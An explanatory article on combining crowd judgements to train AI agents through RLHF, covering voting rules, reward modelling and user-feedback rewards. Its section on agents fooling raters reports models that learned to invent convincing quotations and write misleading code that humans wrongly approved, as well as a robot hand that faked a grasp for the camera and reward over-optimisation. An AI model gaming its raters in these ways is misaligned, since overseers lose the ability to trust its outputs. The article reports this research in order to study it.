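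They study reward models that add up an option's features, such as price and number of stops, each multiplied by a weight. They prove that fitting the weights with Bradley–Terry, or with almost any other standard convex loss function, can violate both properties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates their six-option counterexample, in which the fitted reward reverses a pair on which all the voters agree, even though other weights would match the majority on every pair.

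This can't happen when each option has its own free score, because the Borda count always respects unanimous preferences. But shared weights have to fit every comparison at once. Halpern and colleagues explain that the best overall fit can get a unanimous pair wrong in order to do better on comparisons that affect the loss more. The model needs shared weights to score options that no rater has seen, so it can't avoid this risk by giving each option its own score.

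Ge and colleagues' alternative fills the ranking from the top, taking options in order of how many majority votes they win. An option gets the next place only if some set of weights can put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule has both properties, assuming that a weighted sum of features can express each rater's own ranking. If price were the only feature, a weighted sum could rank the cheapest or the most expensive hotel first, but not one in between.

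Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption by adding a separate correction to each option's reward and keeping the total correction as small as possible. If the majority votes form a cycle, they ignore enough of them to break it, but never a unanimous one. Options that raters haven't seen have no corrections, so in practice the developer can use only the weighted sum, which may still break the rules. On one set of real preferences, a version designed for this purpose had only 16% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry model of the same kind.

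Majority consistency is also a debatable goal. In the travel example, it requires the agent never to ask a question, so 49 of 100 users get the behaviour they like least.

### Choosing at random

When majority preferences form a cycle, any fixed choice leaves most people preferring something else. A maximal lottery instead chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other option, or mixture of options, would get more than half the votes against it on average. Suppose A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40 and C beats A 70–30. The lottery then gives A a 25% chance, B 50% and C 25%. Against this mixture, each of the three options gets exactly half the votes on average.

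Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to training by having an agent compete against versions of itself until no rival can reliably beat it. But the lottery always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one, so this method wouldn't protect the 49 users who want to be asked.

The lottery can also change abruptly when the crowd changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three AI models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, model 1 beats both others and model 2 beats model 3, each by 80–20. Among Spanish speakers, model 3 beats model 1 by 80–20, and the other two results are the same. The lottery always picks model 1 if English speakers make up 51% of users, but picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each if they make up 49%.

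Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose choosing the probabilities that do best under the least favourable mix of users. They tested this on votes from Arena, grouped by the language of the user's question. The ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version spread its choices over several models. This raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and lowered it slightly in the best-served ones.

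Random choice suits some decisions better than others. A company could reasonably offer its staff a mixture of models, but a traveller who makes the same request twice will probably not want the agent to ask a question before booking the first time and book without asking the second.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method meant to improve outcomes for the minority. The method alternates between sorting the preference data into groups and training a reward model for each group. It then trains the agent to raise the expected reward of whichever group is doing worst.

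For the first set of satisfaction figures above, the method chooses B, because A gives one group 0 while B gives every group at least 0.9. For the second set, it chooses A, because B gives one group only 0.1 while A gives every group at least 0.9.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between a single reward and a group's own reward. The bound increases with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with the share of the crowd outside it. For two equally distinctive groups, one with 10% of the crowd and one with 90%, the smaller group's bound is nine times as high. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity. A language model trained on one combined reward became very positive and ignored brevity. The researchers report that their method did better in tests with GPT-2 and a larger language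 model, Tulu2-7B.

The main weakness is that the worst-off group is hard to identify. Comparisons show only differences between options, so each group's reward has an arbitrary zero point, and moving it can change which group counts as worst off. The size of a group doesn't matter, so one traveller with extreme demands could determine the behaviour for 99 others. The developer also has to find the groups first, which is difficult if the groups agree about most of the clips they see, as in the Crowd-PrefRL experiments.

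### Learning how much people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single model but have it predict a range of rewards for each option. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal curve. If A's average is 1.0 higher and both spreads are 0.5, 92% of raters should prefer A. If both spreads are 2.0, only 64% should. The model can therefore distinguish an option that everyone finds mediocre from one that people love or hate.

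The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model's input did not include which criterion each rater had used. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for both combined. A developer can tell from a drop like this that something is missing from the data.

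The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one. The cautious models in the table scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
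|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full set of probabilities | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full set of probabilities, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range made jailbreaks more successful until the researchers also made the model cautious. Caution works here because the two sets of raters disagree about harmful answers. But it penalises every disputed response, so it would probably rank the Pell Grant information even lower.

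### Giving people different agents

If the travel company can tell its users apart, it can give the 51 hurried users behaviour A and the other 49 behaviour B, and everyone gets their first choice. The difficulty is having enough labels. If 500 travellers supply 10,000 labels, a separate reward model for each person has only 20 to learn from. If the company sorts the travellers into four equal groups, each group's model has 2,500 labels, but it will be slightly wrong for everyone whose tastes differ from the group's average.

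Park and colleagues analyse both approaches. For individual rewards, they assume that everyone cares about the same features but weights them differently. The model learns the features from the whole crowd's labels and uses each person's own labels only to set that person's weights. It can reuse the features for anyone who joins later. Park and colleagues prove limits on how much data these methods need under this assumption.

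Separate rewards don't help with decisions that people share, such as which flight a team takes together, or with wishes that conflict with the employer's budget. Halpern and colleagues also warn that an agent fitted to one person may narrow the information that person sees and reinforce their existing views. A travel agent, for example, might never suggest the train to somebody who has always flown.

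### How much comparisons can hide

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far people's average satisfaction can fall below the best possible when a developer learns only from comparisons. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average that a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of the best possible average.

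They assume that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with a number β that sets how reliably people choose what they like better. Even with unlimited users, if each gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This limit is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5.0 when β is 10. Maximal lotteries achieve it exactly. The Borda count does worse, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the limit, or 6.4 when β is 5.

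To see where the loss comes from, let β be 5 and suppose 2.5% of users get 1.0 from option A and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority choose A 99% of the time, and the rest choose it slightly less than half the time, so every vote comes out at about 50–50. A gives about 2.5 times as much average satisfaction as any other option, but the votes don't identify it, because users who care a hundred times as much as others still can't choose A more than 100% of the time.

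With the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour, the distortion of ordinary RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit under some ways of choosing the pairs. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as before. These are worst cases that the researchers constructed, and don't measure how much satisfaction a typical crowd loses.

### When finer answers help

Asking raters for more detail than a vote recovers some of the information that a vote leaves out. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) give the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that both have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions on abortion might cluster at the two extremes and opinions on traffic near the middle.

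In one study, 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. Two methods were then used to predict how 19 of them had answered from the answers of up to 20 others. One averaged the available answers and pulled the result towards a typical distribution. The other used a small neural network trained on earlier questions. With answers reduced to two options, the network needed answers from about 17 people to match averaging the answers of 18. It needed 44% fewer people than averaging with five options, and 54% fewer with eleven.

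Averaging estimates how many people would answer −2 or lower by counting only how many raters did, so it ignores whether the others said −1 or +5. The network can use those differences. It can also learn that one rater is always harsh, so a mild complaint from them suggests that most people are content.

The network also needs training data, which reduces the saving. Kagrecha and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 items and a five-point scale, where averaging uses 20 people per item, or 200,000 labels. The network matches averaging with 14 people per item, plus 20 more people on each of 1,000 training items. That comes to 160,000 labels, a saving of 20%.

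The same 39 people answered every question in the experiment, which rarely happens in a large crowd, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on the results. The finding still suggests that a developer who collects only approvals and rejections would gain little from a more sophisticated way of predicting the crowd's opinion.

### The case for a simple average

The Borda count averages votes and is a reasonable choice for many questions. In the travel example, it selects a behaviour that every user ranks first or second. Halpern and colleagues say this favours broad acceptability over a narrow majority, though critics object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

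The Borda count doesn't require the developer to identify groups or compare one person's satisfaction with another's. It is also fairly stable. If two of the 51 hurried users join the other side, the Condorcet winner changes from A to B, but the Borda totals barely change and B still wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average satisfaction when individual tastes vary in the same way for every option. That condition might roughly hold for hotel décor, but it clearly fails for step-free access, which means little to most travellers and decides whether a few can travel at all. But the researchers warn that giving extra weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, because strong preferences aren't always good ones. The travel company could use the average for most matters and treat access as a fixed requirement that isn't put to a vote.

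### Raters who exaggerate

People who know how their answers will be combined may have a reason to lie. In the travel example, the 51 hurried users can falsely report that they prefer A over C over B. B's points fall from 149 to 98, C's rise from 49 to 100, and A wins with 102. The plan is risky, because if three of the other 49 users also moved C above B, C would win with 103 points, although all 100 users actually prefer B to C.

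Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that raters can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF. They show that a single dishonest rater can almost completely ruin the result of another method, which maximises total welfare, by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case deliver at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1% with 100 raters. The result follows from a classic voting theorem, under which, roughly, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed person decide or only ever choose between two fixed options.

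Park and colleagues propose charging raters for their influence. Each rater reports how strongly they favour each answer, and the charge makes honest reporting their best strategy. But this assumes that the developer knows how raters value influence relative to money, and people who expect to be paid for rating may not accept being charged. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

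Their own proposal estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature and then takes the median. Suppose five raters give price weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last rater claims 50 instead, the mean jumps from 3 to 12, but the median stays at 3. Under certain assumptions, including that the agent can adjust each feature independently of the others, raters gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the number of raters and labels grows. But the median also limits the influence of strong preferences that are honest. If 80% of travellers give step-free access a weight of zero, the median is zero, however much it matters to the rest.

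## Training an agent on the crowd's judgements

After combining the raters' labels, a developer uses them to train the agent, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model to predict the labels, then trains the agent to behave in ways that the reward model scores more highly.

### The training loop

For the travel agent, the loop would run like this:

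1. The agent attempts a batch of bookings on simulated websites, and a program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts clips from the trajectories and pairs them, often choosing pairs that the reward model is unsure about.
3. Raters choose the better clip in each pair, call a tie, or skip a pair they can't judge.
4. If several raters judged the same pair, the program combines their labels, for example with the weights used in Crowd-PrefRL.
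5. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the labels.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to raise the reward model's score.
7. The agent, which now behaves differently, attempts more bookings, and the loop returns to step 2.

In step 5, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' total scores into P, the predicted chance that a rater prefers clip A to clip B. Let μ be the share of raters who actually chose A, with a tie counting as half. The program then adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy loss, added up over all pairs:

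loss = −μ ln P − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)

Suppose A's score is 1.0 higher than B's, so that P is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if a single rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Each pair pulls on the score difference with a force of μ − P, so the expected answer pulls towards A with a force of 0.27 and the surprising one pulls towards B with a force of 0.73. If four out of five raters choose A, the pull stops when the difference reaches 1.39, where P is also 80%.

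Raters never say which step in a clip decided their choice, but training the reward model can often reveal it, because similar steps appear in many clips. If raters keep preferring clips in which the agent reads the cancellation terms, fitting the model to their choices raises its score for that step wherever it occurs.

Raters have to keep supplying labels because the agent's behaviour changes. At first, the agent can barely fill in a form, and the raters' comparisons train the reward model to score the less bad of its clumsy attempts higher. Suppose that among these attempts the cheaper hotel is usually the better choice. A more capable agent may then find a nine-dollar dormitory 40 kilometres from the meeting. No rater has judged anything like it, so the reward model extends the old pattern and gives it a high score. New comparisons that include the dormitory would correct the score.

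Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training to test what happens without new ones. In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting reward model sometimes captured only part of the aim, producing an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it played endless rallies.

In their normal runs on simulated robots, the researchers took a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained agent. They then gradually slowed the labelling, to half the starting rate after 2 million steps and a quarter after 6 million. For video games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, which stopped old behaviour from dominating.

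### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. The agents had no access to the true score, which the researchers used afterwards to measure success. In some runs, contractors compared clips of the agents' behaviour. In others, a program with access to the true score always chose the higher-scoring clip.

For the robots, training on 700 human comparisons per task came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. With 1,400 labels from the program, agents did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The researchers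 suggest that the reward model made learning easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

The games were harder and took 5,500 human comparisons each. These covered about 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of labels from the program, or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat one trained with the same algorithm on the true score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to the cars it was supposed to pass. In Q*bert, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

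The labels cost about as much as the computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that a day's training on a game cost about $25. Choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed worked well in Yuan and colleagues' small test, but Christiano and colleagues found that it made results worse on some tasks.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a failure that isn't in the paper. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to move between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The reward model had predicted the raters' judgements correctly, but those judgements were wrong. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

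Developers have since moved RLHF from games to language and image models. These models are already competent from learning on huge collections of text or pictures, so the labels refine their behaviour instead of teaching it from nothing. The number of labels has also grown. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million votes, roughly 900 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for a game. But people had cast those votes before training began, on pictures from more than 100 other models, so the reward model had to judge the new model's pictures without fresh labels.

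### Using the crowd only to guide exploration

RLHF trains an agent to maximize a reward learned from people's judgements, so the crowd's mistakes become part of the agent's goal. Marcel Torne described the problem to MIT News: "the agent would take the reward function too seriously." His team's paper, *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, introduces Human Guided Exploration, which uses the crowd's labels only to decide where the agent should explore.

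The developer specifies a goal, such as a kitchen with all three doors open. Raters see two situations that the robot has reached and choose the one closer to the goal. A model fitted to these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula estimates each situation's distance d from the goal. The robot picks a situation it has already reached, with probability proportional to e^(−αd), returns to it, and tries random actions from there.

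The number α sets how much the robot relies on the crowd's estimates. Suppose it has reached three situations with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. If α is 1, it returns to them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If α is 5, it returns to the nearest one 99% of the time, which is efficient only if the crowd is right. If α is zero, it ignores the estimates and returns to each equally often.

The robot learns from its own records how to move, without using the labels. If it set out for the microwave and ended up at the cabinet, the attempt failed, but the record is still a correct example of how to reach the cabinet. Researchers call this reuse of records hindsight relabelling. Over many attempts, the robot collects examples for everything it has reached, eventually including the goal.

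A wrong label can therefore send the robot back to a useless corner, but it can't teach the robot that the corner is the goal. When Torne and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to simulated labels, the agent took longer but still succeeded. A developer with a limited budget might run out of time before the agent succeeds.

On six simulated tasks, including mazes and block stacking, the method did better than using the same kind of comparisons as a reward. A program supplied the labels in those tests. For the kitchen task, the researchers also compared their 109 volunteers with four people who gave 1,670 labels. The robot trained on the larger crowd's labels did better. This suggests that a more varied crowd does no harm, but the larger crowd also gave 60% more labels, so the comparison can't show that variety helps.

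The method also worked on a real robot arm, which started with five human demonstrations of each task. The arm learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 labels over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 labels over six hours. Asking for labels more often reduced the practice needed but increased the number of labels. This is worthwhile on a real robot, where practice is slow, but not in simulation.

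Human Guided Exploration suits tasks with a recognisable end point. It could help the travel agent navigate an unfamiliar airline website to a confirmed booking, at least on a simulated site where random clicks do no harm. But the developer has to specify the goal in advance, so the method wouldn't teach the agent which of two confirmed bookings a traveller would prefer.

### When the agent learns to fool its raters

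If raters approve a booking because the agent writes "I checked all the refund rules", the agent can earn approval by writing that sentence without checking anything. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes whatever raters approve more common, including errors they don't notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Thirty-five people recruited online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether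 the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who usually wrote two or three simple tests.

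| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy hardly improved. After RLHF with the specific reward model, people judging the reading answers were wrong more than half the time. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after it.

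The models had become better at appearing correct. Before RLHF, a model might argue for answer A and end up defending B, which raters noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more believable quotations and statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

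Researchers often cited these results as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF. The program cut the reading passages so short that they no longer contained enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward models never received the passages. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model that can't check an argument against the passage can only reward it for sounding good.

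Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues' model had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain why the model couldn't learn the task, but probably not the whole original result.

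A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many developers without a large laboratory's computing power also shorten their inputs. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

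Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers, and the critics didn't repeat that part of the study. But the size of the effect is weak evidence about an agent that has the information it needs to do the job honestly. The programming result is harder to dismiss. Although the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

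An agent probably has most to gain from persuading raters when it can't do the task and they can't check the result. An AI travel agent is in this position if neither it nor its raters can see an airline's refund rules.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating of five, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These measures describe the model's language and don't show how many people would have believed it.

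### Over-training on the reward model

An agent can also exploit mistakes that only the reward model makes. The reward model approximates the raters' judgements, and training reinforces whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour that no rater would like. If training continues for too long, the score keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse. A developer who watches only the reward cannot distinguish this over-training from deception.

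When Ban and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on a reward model alone, the reward kept climbing, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell. This happened both with their own reward model and with a public one, PickScore.

To tell the two failures apart, a developer needs new ratings of the trained agent's behaviour and a careful check of the same items by someone with enough time and information.

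| What is happening | Reward model's score | New ratings from the crowd | Careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is improving | Rises | Rise | Improves |
| Over-training | Rises | Level off or fall | Levels off or gets worse |
| The agent is fooling raters | Rises | Rise | Levels off or gets worse |

Suppose an expert checks 100 of the travel agent's bookings before training and finds 60 good and 40 bad. Ordinary raters approve 54 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones, for an approval rate of 66%. After training, the expert again finds 60 good and 40 bad. Raters still approve 54 of the good ones but now approve 24 of the bad ones, so approval rises to 78% only because more bad bookings are approved. The change to look for is the rise in the share of bad bookings that raters approve, here from 30% to 60%.

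New labels from the same crowd can correct over-training, because raters will reject the strange behaviour and the reward model will learn from that. But new labels make deception worse, since every mistaken approval trains the reward model to favour the trick. Asking more people won't help if they all miss the same thing. The developer has to change what raters can see, as OpenAI did with the white lines, give them more time, or have an expert or a program check the facts.

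### Combining votes with explicit checks

In work that Arena announced in October 2026, Ban and colleagues combined votes and explicit checks in the same reward. The work concerns models that generate images from text, not agents, and the researchers didn't test it on tasks with several steps. But people voting on images tend to choose the more attractive one, even if it leaves out something the user asked for, and this weakness would matter for agents too.

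The researchers trained a reward model on about 5 million votes cast on Arena between April 2025 and June 2026, after removing careless voters and poor requests. They then added rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no questions for a model grader:

- **Requested content.** A language model turned each of 10,000 requests into a checklist, with about 18 questions per request. The picture's score is the share of questions that the model grader answers "yes".
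- **Unwanted additions.** Another checklist penalises things the user didn't ask for, but only if the request calls for strict obedience. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style probably won't mind a few flowers.
- **Known tricks.** After a first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two habits, adding garbled text and turning illustrations into photographs. They wrote a detector for each.

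The researchers put the vote score and the two checklist scores on a common scale and add them together. The detectors work as vetoes. If a detector finds a trick, the picture loses any above-average credit from the votes. Suppose a picture scores 1.5 on votes and 0.2 on requested content, for a total of 1.7. If it contains garbled text, the total drops to 0.2. Avoiding garbled text adds no points, so the image model can't earn reward just by passing the detector. When the researchers gave points for passing the detectors instead, the trained model beat the original in only 52.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.5% with vetoes.

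Examining failures and writing detectors partly replaces the fresh labels used in the 2017 experiments, but it is slower and catches only the tricks that somebody has noticed.

Two AI judges compared pictures from each trained version of FLUX.2-dev with pictures from the original. The table gives each trained version's win rate. Where votes were part of the reward, the version shown was trained with the reward model based on Arena votes.

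| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Neither votes nor the content checklist worked well alone, and the combination won by a wide margin with both judges. The later refinements appeared to help when Gemini was the judge but made little difference when GPT-5.4 was. Gemini's figures are probably inflated, because it was also used, on these same requests, to choose the best version from each training run. In every run with a second image model, Ideogram 4, the researchers added a reward for rendering text correctly. A version trained on only that reward and the votes won 26.6%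 of Gemini's comparisons with the original model.

Human votes on Arena give better evidence of the overall gain. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. On the usual chess rating scale, that means people would prefer the trained model to the original about 60% of the time. The votes were new, and the voters didn't know which model had drawn each picture, so the improvement isn't just over-training on the reward model. These voters may still have missed the same faults as the people whose votes trained the reward model.

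More votes helped, with diminishing returns. Before the vetoes and the averaging, the win rate was 53.7% with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of the more than 5 million. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. A travel company that could afford 100,000 votes might do better to spend the rest of its budget on explicit checks than on more votes.

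People supplied all the votes in this project, but models did nearly all the other judging. A run of 150 training steps produces about 170,000 pictures, and at 18 questions each, the model grader answers up to 3 million questions about requested content. To check the automatic classifier that marks requests as strict or not, two of the researchers labelled 400 requests themselves and agreed with it on 89.5%. Nobody audited the questions about requested content, so a badly worded question could have led training to reward the wrong thing in every picture it applied to.

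Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people do. A developer who uses the same model as agent and grader would therefore need human labels to find out how much of the reward comes from this bias.

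## Using the reactions of live users as reward

A developer can also feed the reactions of live users, such as thanks, corrections and cancelled bookings, into the same training loop as paid labels. These reactions are free, but the developer can't choose who reacts or tell them what to judge.

### Cobot

Cobot was an early agent of this kind. It took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted in virtual rooms and typed commands to act out gestures such as hugs. *Cobot* describes how Isbell, Shelton and colleagues trained the agent on users' reactions from May to October 2000.

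Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two people or remark on the mood of the room. Four other actions brought up sport or politics. The last two started a "roll call", a local word game that people joined if they shared a feeling, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky.

Anyone could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Hugging or spanking it also counted, but less. The program credited feedback to Cobot's latest action and passed some of it back to earlier ones. This was sometimes a mistake, because Cobot also answered questions and a user might have been reacting to an answer instead.

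Cobot's choice of action depended on the situation. For each user, the program tracked how active they were, how often others addressed them, how many of their usual companions were present and what mood their recent gestures expressed. It also tracked which room Cobot was in and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. Each of these features made each action more or less likely, by an amount learned from that user's feedback. One extra feature was always on, and captured what the user liked regardless of the situation.

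Cobot learned separately for each user, then combined the results for whoever was in the room. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) explain in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that people's tastes differed too much for a single shared reward. Feedback was also scarce, at fewer than 700 rewarded or punished actions a month, and separate learning kept each learning problem small. The researchers expected a few users to supply most of the training and didn't want them to control how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

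Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, or 5%. Of the 254 people who gave any, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, while one person, User M, did so 594 times. Cobot learned to start roll calls 99% of the time for User M, and its behaviour shifted towards roll calls when M came into the room and back again when M left. For User S, who gave feedback 69 times, it learned to choose social comments 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. For most people it learned almost nothing, because they had given too little feedback or had no clear preference. A few preferences depended on the situation. User O, for example, disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

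Isbell and colleagues argue that Cobot's training did not fail, even though its average reward fell during the experiment. Users M and S gave less feedback over time although Cobot's behaviour had come to match their preferences, apparently because they saw no need to keep rewarding it. Boredom could also explain some of the decline, since LambdaMOO's users valued novelty. The travel company would have the same difficulty, because a traveller who thanked the agent for its first ten bookings may say nothing about the eleventh, whether it was good or bad.

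### Turning reactions into rewards

Developers now use many more kinds of reaction, and each has more than one possible meaning.

| Reaction | Possible reward | What else it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | +1 or −1 | The user liked the tone, or disliked the news |
| Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Points for acceptance, a penalty for rejection | The user didn't read it, or was interrupted |
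| Editing the result | Points for whatever the user keeps | The user's plans changed |
| Correcting the agent in words | A penalty, or training towards the corrected answer | The user has added a new request |
| Praise | Points | The user is being polite |
| Leaving | A penalty, or nothing | The user got what they needed |

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple reward for acceptances. Cursor's code editor predicts a programmer's next change, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

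0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of coding, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

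A developer can easily raise the acceptance rate without making suggestions more useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on this rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. The definition of rejection can also distort the reward. In a system described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, which would penalise a long suggestion that takes more time than that to read.

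Corrections contain more information than a thumbs-down. If a traveller replaces the hotel the agent chose with one beside the office, the company learns which hotel would have been right. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a coding assistant at Tencent Cloud. The system waits until a programmer has finished with a piece of code, then treats the version left in the file as the answer the assistant should have given. A language model trims that version to what the programmer needed at the time, and the assistant learns to reproduce the trimmed version. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that programmers fix the assistant's mistakes because they are responsible for the result. The assistant will also learn any mistakes they miss.

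Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, combined purchases with corrections, using logs from the retailer JD.com. In the first stage, the agent received a reward of 1 if the product the customer eventually bought came first in its list, 0.63 if it came second, 0.5 if it came third, and nothing if it was outside the top ten. This stage used only conversations that ended in a purchase, so it gave no evidence about what other customers wanted.

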